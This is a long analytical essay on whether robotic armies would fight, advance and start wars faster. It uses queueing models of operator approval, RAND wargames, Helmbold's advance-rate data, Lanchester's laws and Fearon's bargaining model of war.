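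Adding four robots makes approval take five times as long, or five minutes, and a target such as a truck will not usually stay in view for that long. The operator still spends only 20 seconds on each approval, and the rest of the time is waiting. Requests wait because they arrive in bunches, and the operator can't use quiet minutes to work ahead on requests that have not arrived.

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If every approval took exactly 20 seconds, the mean wait would be 2 minutes 40 seconds with 14 robots and would still grow without limit with 15. Real requests would probably bunch together more than random ones, because all the robots meet the enemy at about the same time, and this would lengthen the delay.

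An army could shorten the delay by adding operators. With 14 robots, a second operator sharing the same queue would cut the mean time from five minutes to about 26 seconds. An army would therefore have to give up individual approval only if it had too few trained operators for its robots, which is likely if it bought the robots because it was short of soldiers.

An army could also tell the operator to approve requests faster. At ten seconds per approval, the mean time from request to approval with 14 robots falls to 19 seconds, but the operator has half as long to notice that a truck is an ambulance. The army could instead let the robots fire after a few seconds unless a supervisor cancels. Requests would still queue, and a supervisor of 14 robots who spent 20 seconds on each would reach the average request more than four minutes after the robot had fired.

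People may also choose to slow robots down. The Army and DARPA had soldiers command simulated robots that were much more autonomous than real ones. Breaking Defense reported that the biggest obstacle might be humans micromanaging them.

### When the link breaks

If the enemy jams the link, the service rate falls to zero, and adding a second operator doesn't help. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the robot will then stop, drive back to where it last had a signal, or carry on under its last instructions. The enemy can easily disarm a robot that stops fighting whenever it loses contact, but one that keeps choosing and attacking targets without contact is an autonomous weapon.

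Armies can put off this choice by building better links. NGC2 uses private 5G, satellites and ground radio so that one can replace another, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). According to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026), the 4th Infantry Division practised overcoming jammers in an early 2026 exercise that also increased the number of networked artillery systems from one to six. At the division's May exercise, a team playing the enemy attacked the network with jamming and hacking. Ukraine's operators have satellite links and fibre-optic cable, and their robots still mostly depend on human commands.

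A likely compromise is a robot that needs an operator's permission to attack while it has a communications link and acts alone when it loses the link, perhaps only within a set area and for a set time. This would give the enemy partial control over the decision, because jamming the link would also switch the robots to autonomous attack, possibly at a moment neither government would have chosen.

### RAND's two games

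RAND compared remote and autonomous vehicles in a tabletop wargame before the war in Ukraine had produced any evidence on how they differ. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) used a commercial wargame with rewritten rules and combat statistics. In the game, an American rifle company (Blue) with light and medium robotic combat vehicles and drones attacked a Russian rifle company (Red) that was defending a concealed position in the Baltic states in the 2030s. Red's armoured vehicles were conventional (Keller, 2021, *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are*).

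The players fought two games. In the first, or baseline, game people operated the robots remotely under three restrictions, which Wallace and Mills list:

- A control vehicle needed a direct line of sight to its robots.
- Control worked only while Red was not attacking the link electronically.
- Each control vehicle could run only two robots, so Blue could not mass them against one position.

In the second game, Blue's robots could move to good positions and detect, identify and attack targets without human help. They always did what the players wanted.

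The remotely operated robots in the first game had clear disadvantages compared with both autonomous robots and ordinary crewed vehicles, and Red could exploit these easily. Under the game's rules, Red could jam the radio link between the robots and their crewed control vehicle, and a hill or wood between them would also block it. Red could also knock out the control vehicle, which Keller points out would disable the robots that depended on it. The robots therefore still relied on a crew close enough to be killed, and unlike crewed vehicles, they also needed a radio link to operate.

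Blue's players used the robots as armed scouts and often openly as bait, a role in which a commander would hesitate to use a crew. Red could stay still because Blue had limited means of finding it and shelling it from a distance. Sending a robot forward gave Red a reason to fire, and firing would reveal Red's position.

Wallace and Mills object that the result was a foregone conclusion, given how different the two sets of robots were. They had a stake in this, since Wallace led the Army's work on robotic combat vehicles and both were arguing against waiting for full autonomy, but they are right on this point. RAND gave the remote robots serious limits and the autonomous ones perfect obedience, then found that the autonomous ones did better. The comparison shows how players use such machines once they have them, but not how often an autonomous robot would shoot the wrong truck, and it rests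 on only two games in one setting. RAND presented the project as an experiment in putting AI into wargames and said that later work could make both the play and the machines more realistic.

Practice since then has confirmed some of the rules and made others outdated. The limit of two robots per control vehicle matches the Fort Irwin demonstration. Breaking Defense reported that an infantry battalion in a September 2021 exercise used two stand-in robots to scout routes, deny helicopter landing zones and block an intersection. RAND's players used their robots in similar ways. Ukraine has also used a robot as bait in combat, sending one of the three in its May 2026 attack to draw the defenders' attention.

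The line-of-sight rule is the most outdated of the baseline rules. Satellite links and relay drones let Ukrainian operators work far from their robots, so an enemy can't disarm the robots just by destroying a nearby vehicle. The baseline rules would also have made it very hard to mass remotely operated robots the way Ukraine did in its failed November assault near Lyman.

RAND's two games also left out an arrangement that now looks quite likely, in which robots drive themselves but a person still approves each attack. The Fort Knox team worked this way. This arrangement avoids the need for two people per robot, but attacks still wait in a queue for approval.

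### The battlefield singularity

Some Chinese military writers have applied the idea of the overloaded operator to whole armies. Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college wrote that combat will keep getting faster until it reaches a "singularity", after which the human brain can't keep up with the changing situation and people have to hand most decisions to machines. Scharre, who quotes the passage, notes that the retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain had a similar idea, which they called "hyperwar".

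In Scharre's account, armies build each unit from three to five smaller ones because a commander can't direct a hundred subordinates at once. Software doesn't have that limit, so it could direct hundreds or thousands of machines that move separately and converge to attack. A human defender couldn't follow them all and would have to automate too. People on both sides would set aims and watch. Decisions would arrive faster than people could deal with them at every level of command, including the general's.

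A platoon of robots in a firefight may need a new decision every second, but a general choosing which river line to attack in a campaign doesn't, because the vehicles still take hours to get there. Scharre wrote in 2023 that humans were unlikely to lose control over a whole war in the near or even the medium term. AI has since improved faster than most people expected, so his forecast of when this could happen deserves less weight than his explanation of how it could.

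Chinese writing has become more practical since. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with officers' statements and press reports. Much of this material is about speeding up the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. Major General Zeng Haiqing writes of "instant kills" and of cheap uncrewed vehicles and drones that divide up tasks and attack together. Two writers from an air defence brigade propose a command system that works like a delivery app. It would post a live list of targets, compare the weapons that could hit each one and assign one of them, without anyone picking the weapon in advance.

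The technical papers deal more narrowly with recognising targets, planning the paths of swarms and sending data with less delay. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single operator could control more than 200 drones in tests by the National University of Defense Technology. If each drone needed permission even once an hour, the operator would receive more than three requests a minute, which is the most one person can handle in the queueing example.

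It is uncertain how much of this the Chinese army can do, and Wang and colleagues warn that journals may not reflect practice. The amount of research on bandwidth and interference suggests that Chinese engineers consider communications an unsolved problem. An earlier Chinese statement was more cautious than Chen's prediction. Wallace and Mills report that when China showed its Sharp Claw 1 ground robot in 2020, Bai Mengchen said a human would authorise lethal attacks.

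### Mistakes and decoys

An operator who spends 20 seconds approving an attack also uses that time to check the target. If the software wrongly labeled one target in a hundred as hostile, fourteen robots together making 2.8 requests a minute would, without this check, attack the wrong thing about 1.7 times an hour. An operator who caught four mistakes out of five would reduce this to one every three hours. These error rates are invented, but they show that even a small error rate produces regular mistakes when the machines work fast.

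The operator may not catch four out of five errors. Matei and Reed cite a warning by the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system too much, especially one that has usually been right. An operator who has approved 200 correct requests may give the next one little thought. In that case the approval takes 20 seconds and prevents few errors. An army that measured this could reasonably question the delay, but it could also give the operator fewer robots.

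Wang and colleagues add that existing AI systems are well suited to finding and classifying possible targets, but that tactical decisions are harder because they require a model of how the world works, including physical causes and the risks of an action. They accept that many shots are still simple enough for software. They were judging the systems of late 2025, which are well behind today's.

Better software will not help much if the enemy controls what the sensors detect. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) urges the American military, among other things, to use AI for deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the "fog of war machines" the report imagines as software that directs decoys, sends fake radio traffic and moves real troops while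 no satellite is overhead.

The RAND team supports this with the computer science result that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means no known method can guarantee a quick exact solution to every large case. This is weaker support than it seems, because programs often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. The team argues more convincingly that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

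Decoys would especially hurt an army that requires an operator to approve each target. Enough false targets to raise the requests from 2 to 2.8 a minute would lengthen the operator's mean response time from one minute to five. Robots that didn't need approval would respond at once but waste ammunition on the decoys. In both cases the defender gains time, and the attacker benefits little from its fast decision cycle.

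### Central or local command

A fast platoon also needs new orders when it finishes its task, and these come from a slower headquarters. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* traces the American staff system back to Napoleon and calls for smaller staffs with AI agents, which it expects to cut decisions from days to minutes. The Army has moved some way towards this with its NGC2 command system, which reached the scale of a division in July 2026. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized". Until headquarters speed up, robots that clear a village in ten minutes may wait hours for their next orders.

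One way to avoid slow staffs would be to give a central system all the data and let it command every vehicle directly. Scharre leans toward this idea when he writes that AI command would not need the usual hierarchy and might work better without it. Matei and Reed see the same temptation in human command, when a senior commander with a perfect view of the battlefield starts to micromanage small decisions.

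RAND's 2026 report argues that AI need not favour either extreme. It predicts that armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it, because command is limited mainly by information and less by thinking speed. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and AI would make both cleverer without giving either one the other's knowledge.

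The disagreement with Scharre depends on whether a central system could get information from the front in time. On land it often could not. Sidharth Kaushal, a British defence analyst, made this point about Chinese plans for centralised AI command in an article by Breaking Defense (2024). A headquarters may be safe deep underground, but it needs hundreds or thousands of connections to exposed units, and an enemy can jam, hack or destroy those connections. CSIS expects China to attack American command networks in the same way. Hills and buildings can also block signals without any enemy action, so RAND's argument probably holds better for ground forces than for aircraft high above them.

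In a robot army, however, giving a local unit freedom to act when it is out of contact means letting software decide whom to attack. The American version of mission command relies on trained subordinates who share the commander's understanding and can act on the purpose of an order when its details no longer fit. A human lieutenant sent to stop traffic on a road, for example, may see that the trucks are full of refugees and let them pass. Software can act only on as much of the commander's purpose as someone managed to write down beforehand.

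## Whether a robotic army could advance and win faster

Removing people from decisions shortens a campaign only if the army was waiting for those decisions. If its vehicles are waiting for fuel, or for engineers to bridge a river, software that picks targets in a second won't get them moving any sooner. The most an army could gain depends on how much of the campaign it spends waiting for someone to decide:

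speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of time spent waiting for decisions)

If an army spends 10% of a campaign waiting for decisions, instant decisions would make the campaign about 1.1 times as fast, and if it spends 50%, twice as fast. The real gain would be smaller because delays overlap. A battalion waiting three hours for orders may use that time to refuel, which it would have to do even if the orders came at once.

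### What sets the pace

Some of the things that limit an advance depend on having a crew, and others hardly do.

| Limit on the advance | Effect of removing the crew |
|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | Small. A robot can be lighter without armour to protect people, but rough ground is still hard for self-driving software |
| Hours of movement per day | Helps. Crews have to eat and sleep |
| Fuel or batteries | Little for large vehicles. Small electric robots need frequent recharging |
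| Ammunition | Almost none. A truck still has to bring it forward |
| Repair | Hurts. A crew can refit a thrown track or clear a jammed gun on the spot |
| Mines | Helps somewhat. A commander can afford to lose robots finding a way through, but supply trucks still need a cleared lane |
| Rivers | Almost none. Heavy vehicles need a bridge, a ferry or a ford |
| Enemy fire | Helps if commanders accept losses they would refuse with crews. The robot is no harder to hit |

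Autonomy would probably have its largest effect on how commanders respond to enemy fire. A crewed column that drives into an ambush usually stops to treat its wounded and bring up infantry. A column of robots could leave its wrecks behind and drive on, though it would arrive with fewer vehicles and nobody to repair them.

### Armies stand still most of the time

The best historical evidence suggests that the speed of vehicles has very little to do with how fast armies advance. In *Rates of Advance in Historical Land Combat Operations*, a study for the US Army, Helmbold (1990) analysed about 3,350 advances from roughly four centuries. He estimated that loaded tanks and heavy trucks could cover about 300 km a day by road. Yet in 210 cases where motorised forces moved unopposed, their typical pace was about a tenth that of record-setting runners and walkers over the same length of time. Infantry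 in heavy fighting moved at about a tenth of the motorised forces' pace.

Helmbold concluded that unopposed forces stand still about 90% of the time and heavily engaged ones about 99%. By his trend lines, infantry in heavy fighting advance just under 2 km a day, and lightly opposed forces with horses or vehicles advance roughly 20 km a day. Individual campaigns vary widely. Grant's army averaged about 17 km a day for 19 days in the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, and Soviet rifle units reached 30 km a day in early 1945. The pharaoh Thutmose III marched to Megiddo at about 32 km a day in the fifteenth century BC.

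A force that stands still 90% of the time moves for less than two and a half hours a day, so crews' need for sleep can't explain most of the delay. In Helmbold's data, mechanised units under heavy fire advanced about as slowly as infantry. When heavily engaged forces did move, their pace was within a factor of two or three of that of lightly engaged forces, so the enemy slows an advance mainly by making it stop.

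It is less clear what armies are waiting for. Helmbold suggested that they spend the time on supply and command: deciding what to do next, scouting, and waiting for artillery, engineers or ammunition. If command takes up most of that time, automation could help a great deal. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) describes how staffs now collect, compare and interpret information by hand, one step after another. Machines could take over much of this work, which might shorten the pauses more than speeding up each step would.

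Two of Helmbold's findings count against the idea that faster coordination would speed up an advance. The telegraph, telephone and radio all came into use during the period he studied and greatly sped up the sending of orders, but he found no consistent rise in rates of advance. Small units have fewer people to coordinate, so they should have advanced faster, but in heavy fighting the reported daily rates rose with the size of the force. Hourly rates while forces were actually moving did fall with size, but only up to about 1,000 people.

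The records of past advances are too messy to rule out a moderate gain from faster command. Most describe advances that succeeded, and Helmbold thought the reported rates of advance might be three to five times too low. The better statistical studies explained only about a third of the variation in those rates, and he thought the rest might be largely chance.

The Dupuy Institute's *Advance Rates in Combat* (2023) separates movement before a battle, which is often fast, from movement against an enemy who is fighting back. Elsewhere, the institute estimates that armies advance one-third to one-half as fast in cities as outside them. A robot army would probably slow down in cities too, since it would still have to search buildings.

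### The Baltic wargames

Crewed armies can move much faster than Helmbold's averages when the defence is weak, at least in wargames. RAND ran a series between summer 2014 and spring 2015 in which Russia invaded Estonia and Latvia with about a week's warning. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) reports that Russian forces in the games reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both in 36 to 60 hours.

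The main roads from the border are about 200 km long to Tallinn and 210 to 275 km long to Riga, so the simulated Russian forces advanced at roughly 80 to 180 km a day. They fought their way forward about as fast as real armies travel unopposed. Helmbold's few records of such moves, called administrative moves, range from 50 to 120 km a day.

Shlapak and Johnson give four reasons for the result:

- Russia had 22 manoeuvre battalions to NATO's 12, and NATO had no main battle tanks in the field.
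- Russia had ten separate artillery battalions and NATO had none.
- NATO's light infantry couldn't move fast enough to retreat, so the Russians could pin them down or drive round them.
- NATO aircraft did a lot of damage but didn't have time to stop the attack without heavy ground forces to slow it.

Faster Russian decisions would leave NATO with much the same choice. At 30 km an hour, the drive to Tallinn takes about seven hours, which leaves 53 of the 60 hours for fighting and waiting. If automation removed a quarter of those 53 hours, the Russians would arrive after about 47 hours instead of 60, and NATO would still need a long build-up to retake the city. By contrast, Shlapak and Johnson found that about seven NATO brigades, three of them heavily armoured, might prevent the quick defeat if they were ready when the war began.

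Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine gives some reason to doubt the 36-hour figure. In CIGI's *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), Amos Fox, a retired US Army officer, describes how Russian armoured columns advanced along a handful of roads. Ukrainian sensors found them, and armed drones and other forces destroyed many of their vehicles. Russian columns also used a few main roads in the Baltic games, which RAND ran before cheap drones were common.

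### Lanchester's square law

An army might also save time by winning its battles faster. The standard model of this is the square law of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked it out around the start of the First World War. Each side's losses per hour equal the enemy's numbers times the enemy's killing rate, which is how many vehicles one enemy vehicle destroys per hour. If the sides have A and B vehicles with killing rates a and b, then:

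A's losses per hour = b × B

B's losses per hour = a × A

Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the losses over time gives a quantity that stays constant during the battle:

a × A² − b × B²

A side's fighting strength is therefore its killing rate times the square of its numbers.

Suppose 300 vehicles fight 200 of the same type, and each destroys one enemy vehicle every 50 hours, or 0.02 an hour. At the start, the larger side loses 4 vehicles an hour and the smaller side loses 6. The gap then widens because the smaller side has fewer vehicles left to shoot with. When the smaller side has none left, the larger side still has √(300² − 200²), or about 224. The battle takes (1/0.02) × artanh(200/300), or about 40 hours, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent.

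Now let automation double the killing rate of one side or both.

| Killing rates | Winner | Winner's vehicles left | Length of battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.02 | Larger side | 224 | 40 hours |
| Both 0.04 | Larger side | 224 | 20 hours |
| Only the larger side 0.04 | Larger side | 265 | 18 hours |
| Only the smaller side 0.04 | Larger side | 100 | 62 hours |

If both sides automate, the battle takes half as long, but the same side wins with the same number of survivors. If only the smaller side automates, the battle lasts 50 percent longer because the two sides are more evenly matched. The smaller side would need 2.25 times its enemy's killing rate to draw.

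Removing crews could also lengthen a battle, because soldiers rarely fight to the last vehicle. If both killing rates are 0.02 and the smaller side withdraws after losing 30% of its vehicles, the battle ends after about 11 hours. Robots don't fear death, so a commander could order them to fight until none were left, and the battle would then last the full 40 hours.

Even a much shorter battle may shorten the campaign only slightly. Suppose the winner of the 40-hour battle needs ten days to bring up fuel and replacements before it can attack again. Halving the battle would cut the time from the start of one attack to the start of the next by about 7%, from 280 hours to 260.

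The square law assumes that every vehicle can shoot at any enemy vehicle, but in real ground combat, hills, woods and buildings hide most of them from one another, so a larger force often can't use all its guns at once. The law also assumes constant killing rates, but these change during a battle. Defenders who have dug in kill attackers faster than the attackers kill them, until the defenders run out of ammunition or the attackers get around them.

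In *Air Battles and Ground Battles*, Helmbold (1971) tested the relationship on 92 land battles, mostly from the nineteenth century. He found that the ratio of the two sides' killing rates varied with the ratio of their initial numbers, whereas in the simple law these rates don't depend on numbers.

The law's biggest gap for an argument about speed is that it leaves out territory. An army can destroy more vehicles than it loses and still not advance. In a 1990 study, Helmbold found that rates of advance were practically independent of how far one side outnumbered the other, although they were correlated with other measures of fighting power.

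### Quantity against quality

In a January 2026 report, Burdette and his RAND colleagues used the square law to argue for large numbers of cheap robots. They divided warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

For the first competition, the RAND team uses an example from 1945. Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to offset this, because 3² = 9. The team suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage a side can expect against a sophisticated enemy.

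ScienceBlog gives a modern version, with 300 excellent aircraft against 950 simpler ones. If each of the 300 is nine times as lethal, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, while the larger force's is 950², or 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, the 950 simpler aircraft would cost about as much as 202 of the better ones, so the larger force would also cost less.

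In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more overall. Robotic aircraft change this because they don't need pilot training, life support or ejection seats. An air force could store them for years, as it does missiles, and test them occasionally.

The argument is weaker for ground robots. Lanchester's linear law covers combat fought as a series of duels, where a side's strength is its killing rate times its numbers, rather than times the square of its numbers. Under that law the 300, with nine times the killing rate, would easily beat the 950, because their strength would be 2,700 against 950. Combat in open sky is probably closer to the square law, while robots advancing down a village street in single file are closer to the linear one. An army with many cheap ground robots needs space for them to fight at the same time, and defenders choose positions that deny it that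 space.

### Hiding against finding

RAND's second competition affects whether an attacker can surprise the defender. Armies have usually planned deception haphazardly and relied on talented amateurs, as the Allies did when they invented phantom armies before D-Day. The software RAND imagines could plan deception continuously, including which real forces to reveal. A defender that sees ten possible attacking forces and can't tell which is real has to spread out its reserves, so the attacker may break through quickly at one point.

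A defender can use the same software to hide its guns, though, and more easily, because the guns can stay still and under cover. The attacker's vehicles eventually have to leave cover, giving off heat, dust and noise as they move. Better deception would therefore help an attacker more before the assault than during it, and might speed up the first day of an advance but not the next two weeks.

The cyber competition also matters for a robot army because thousands of its vehicles may run the same software. The RAND team thinks AI could help defenders by writing code with fewer flaws. But an intruder who took over the AI guarding a network would gain access to the whole network, which in a robot army could include control of the vehicles.

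### Breakthrough or a thicker defence

Much of the disagreement over robots in offensives is about whether an attacker can cross ground that the enemy watches constantly. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather a large force. He argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear plan for using them, and he considers US operations in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. Before the war in Ukraine, *Robotic Swarms in Offensive Maneuver* (Hurst, 2017) presented swarms as a development of manoeuvre warfare, in which an army tries to outmanoeuvre its enemy instead of grinding it down.

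*Achtung-Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025) gives one of the more detailed plans. Its "swarm maneuver group" for use over land would have 1,012 uncrewed aircraft per regiment, and a corps of nine regiments would have more than 9,000. Most would be cheap machines that crash into their targets, while others would scout, jam radars or relay signals. The group would avoid strongpoints and instead attack depots and headquarters far behind the front. Because nobody is on board, a commander could try attacks that would get too many people killed in crewed aircraft.

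Bolen's historical models include Benjamin Grierson's raid of 1863, in which 1,700 Union cavalry rode through Confederate territory for 16 days. They covered 970 km, or about 60 km a day, and destroyed more than 80 km of railway and telegraph wire. They also kept a Confederate division busy while Grant crossed the Mississippi. The raiders moved about three and a half times as fast as Grant's army, but they didn't have to hold the ground they crossed.

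Bolen's plan gives little support to the idea of a fast robot army on land. He leaves ground robots out of this version to keep the group mobile and fast. He also writes that the groups wouldn't achieve decisive results on their own, but would open the way for mostly crewed forces. The campaign would move only as fast as those forces and their supply trucks. Bolen admits that the aircraft don't yet have enough endurance or good enough control systems, and that bad weather would hamper them. Fog grounded drones for two days during the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia.

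*Massive Attack*, from the British Army's think tank CHACR, goes further than Bolen by calling for large concentrations of attack drones as a standalone force. Both compare today's drones with the first tanks, which armies used to support infantry, and Bolen points to Germany's victories in 1939 and 1940, when tanks and aircraft operated in large groups. The comparison is a good reason not to judge robots only by their first battles. But Germany's success in 1940 depended on organising its tanks better than France, which had plenty of its own, so it doesn't follow that an attacker would break through if both sides had learned to use their robots equally well.

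Fox, by contrast, expects better sensing to make wars longer. If anything that moves is likely to be seen and hit, armies will dig in or retreat into cities, and wars will use up more ammunition and kill more civilians. He argues that long-range strikes work best against dense columns on predictable roads, such as the Iraqi forces that American aircraft destroyed on the "Highway of Death" in 1991. Such strikes do much less against troops in bunkers or buildings. This favours the defence, since an advancing army has to use roads and the defender doesn't.

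Fox still wants to send mobile autonomous systems forward to destroy targets, attack the enemy's data and disrupt its decisions, so that armies can avoid a long war of attrition. He and Bolen agree that an attacker has to break up the defender's system before the main force arrives. They disagree more about how often this will work against an enemy doing the same.

The war in Ukraine mostly supports Fox. The front had reached a relative stalemate by the summer of 2022, and Russian drones reportedly stopped the 28-robot assault in November 2026. Operation Vivaldi gained ground, but by then Ukraine had gained an advantage over Russia's drone crews in that area. This fits the argument in Hudson Institute's *Ukraine's Drone War* that manoeuvre still matters but increasingly depends on first wearing down the enemy's sensors, artillery and electronic warfare.

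The length of a campaign depends heavily on how long this first phase takes. Automation would shorten that phase if the attacker could destroy drones, operators and jammers faster than the defender replaced them. But the defender can automate too, and can replace a cheap robot much sooner than a trained soldier. In a war between two countries that each build tens of thousands of robots a month, the rate of destruction could be very high while the front line hardly moves.

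Between evenly matched armies, slow attrition currently seems more likely than a quick win. But the war in Ukraine isn't a direct test of fully automated armoured forces, because Ukraine's ground robots mostly depend on remote operators. Against a weak or surprised defender, a robot army might well win in days. The Baltic war games suggest that a crewed army might too, so such a victory wouldn't show that removing the crews had caused it.

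### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a deep advance against a defender with comparable drones and robots. Gains of a few kilometres wouldn't show whether robots favour attack or defence, since armies also gain ground in wars of attrition. An advance of 50 km in a week, with supplies keeping up, would be much harder to explain if robots mainly help the defence. If automated attacks kept stopping within range of the defender's drones, even after the attackers had plenty of robots and practice, the argument that robots make breakthroughs possible would look weak.

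Armies could also use robots' logs to find out why their advances stop. Helmbold complained that historical sources record when and how far forces moved but very little about what made them start or halt. The British study *Historical Analysis for the Realistic Representation of Time in Combat Simulations* (2004) had to go back through campaigns from the Second World War to the Gulf War to study the time between orders. Ground robots can automatically record their position, fuel, ammunition and messages. From these logs, an army could calculate how much of each halt was spent waiting for approval or orders, and use the measured figure in the formula for the speed-up.

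An army could use a controlled trial to measure how much human approval slows an attack. DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to use up to 250 air and ground robots to help infantry seize eight city blocks in four to six hours, according to Bolen. An army could run an attack like this many times against soldiers who were free to jam, hide and lay mines. An operator would approve each simulated shot in half the runs, and the software would fire on its own in the other half. If removing approval cut the time from six hours to three, it would matter a great deal for the speed of a campaign. If it saved only ten minutes, most of the delay would have other causes.

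## Whether an army without soldiers at risk makes war easier to start

Robots could make war more likely even if they advanced no faster than crewed vehicles. A government deciding whether to fight has to consider how many of its own soldiers will die and how voters, parents and generals will react. If it expects almost none of its soldiers to die, it may fight over a province it would otherwise have left alone.

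### What casualties cost a government

FPRI (2019), an American foreign-policy institute, argued that military robots lower the political barriers to going to war because they eliminate human casualties. It noted that American presidents have traditionally used force only as a last resort, after diplomacy and economic pressure.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues expect the effect of keeping soldiers out of danger to depend on the enemy's strength. They expect governments to win public support more easily for a war against a weaker country, whose defenders may turn to terrorism. Between countries of similar strength, they expect more "low intensity" conflicts, any of which could grow into a larger war.

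American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen fit the idea that governments use force more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. The United States kept up the strikes for years in places where it would probably not have sent an army. But the campaigns stayed small, and the militants could do little to the United States in return, so the strikes are weak evidence about a war with Russia or China.

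Russia's behaviour provides evidence for both sides. It has kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of casualties, so heavy losses don't necessarily stop a government that controls the press and faces no real elections. But when it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country, and it has since relied mainly on volunteers attracted by large payments. Its leaders evidently see a political risk in forcing people to fight. According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the Russian military wants robots to replace soldiers rather than support them. If that worked, a government could start a large war without a call-up.

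### What a war is worth

War becomes more attractive to a state when fighting would do it less harm, but it doesn't follow that the state will fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, sets out the bargaining model usually used to separate how attractive war is from whether states will fight.

Two states dispute a territory with a total value of 1. If they fight, the challenger wins all of it with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting costs the challenger c, in the same units. On average, war is therefore worth this much to it:

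value of war = p − c

The challenger will accept any share of the territory above that value.

Suppose the challenger has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) and now holds 0.35 of the territory. If its losses in a war would equal 0.2 of the territory's value, fighting is worth 0.3, which is less than it already has, so it keeps the peace. If robots cut those losses to 0.05, fighting is worth 0.45, and the challenger would rather fight than keep its 0.35.

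The challenger gains by fighting only if the cost of war falls below 0.15. Even if removing soldiers eliminated all casualties, it would lower the cost that far only if casualties made up more than a quarter of the original 0.2. The rest of the cost is money, lost trade, sanctions and the risk that the war gets out of hand.

Between nuclear-armed states, the risk of escalation could easily outweigh everything else. Suppose nuclear retaliation would do the challenger 20 times as much harm as the territory is worth. A 1% chance of retaliation then adds an expected loss of 0.2 times the territory's value, which is more than the robots saved. Fearon makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that even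 very capable AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces or stop its missiles. A state with hugely superior conventional forces therefore still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

The current division of the territory also matters. A challenger that already held half the territory, in line with its chance of winning, would not want a war that brought it any losses, however small. Reducing the losses from war is most dangerous where a state holds much less than it thinks it could win. Taiwan is the obvious case, since China claims all of it and governs none of it.

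### Why the two sides might still fight

The other state, the defender, would also suffer losses in a war. If those losses are 0.2, war is worth 0.3 to it, and it would rather let the challenger have up to 0.7 of the territory than fight.

| Who has robots | Challenger's cost | Defender's cost | Challenger's share that both sides prefer to war | Effect on the present share of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
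| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 to 0.70 | None |
| Challenger only | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 to 0.70 | Defender has to give up at least 0.10 |
| Defender only | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.55 | None |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | Defender has to give up at least 0.10 |

In every row, some peaceful division is better for both sides than war. The range of such divisions is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, and even a war between robots costs something. If each government knew the other's strength and costs, and could trust it to keep a deal, the use of robots would shift the border without a war. The challenger would threaten war, and the defender would hand over a tenth of the territory.

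Fearon considered three reasons why states might miss such a deal. He gave little weight to the idea that some things can't be divided, because states can usually settle those disputes with money, as the United States did when it paid Spain for the Philippines. He gave more weight to the other two, that governments don't know enough about each other and that they can't commit to a deal. Robots could make both problems worse.

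The first problem is incomplete information, because the defender doesn't know whether the challenger would fight. Even a challenger that never would has good reason to claim that robots have greatly reduced its losses from war, since the defender might then concede the extra 0.10. If the defender concedes, it keeps 0.55 for certain. If it refuses, it keeps 0.65 when the challenger is bluffing and gets a war worth 0.3 when it isn't. Refusing is therefore better as long as the chance that the challenger would fight is below about 29%. If the defender has robots too, war is worth 0.45 to it, and refusing is better whenever that chance is below 50%. A defender with robots would therefore refuse more demands, including some from challengers that would go to war.

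A state can't reliably promise not to use strength it gains later, because no court or police force would make it keep the promise. Suppose that in two years the challenger will have a large robot army that raises its chance of winning to 0.8 and cuts its cost of fighting to 0.05. It will then insist on at least 0.75, leaving the defender at most 0.25. If the defender fights now, it can expect 0.3 after subtracting its cost of 0.2. A defender that cares mostly about the long run may therefore attack before the robots arrive.

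An advantage in attacking first creates a more immediate commitment problem. Say that whichever side attacks first raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.5 + f. No division of the territory then satisfies both sides if

2f > challenger's cost + defender's cost

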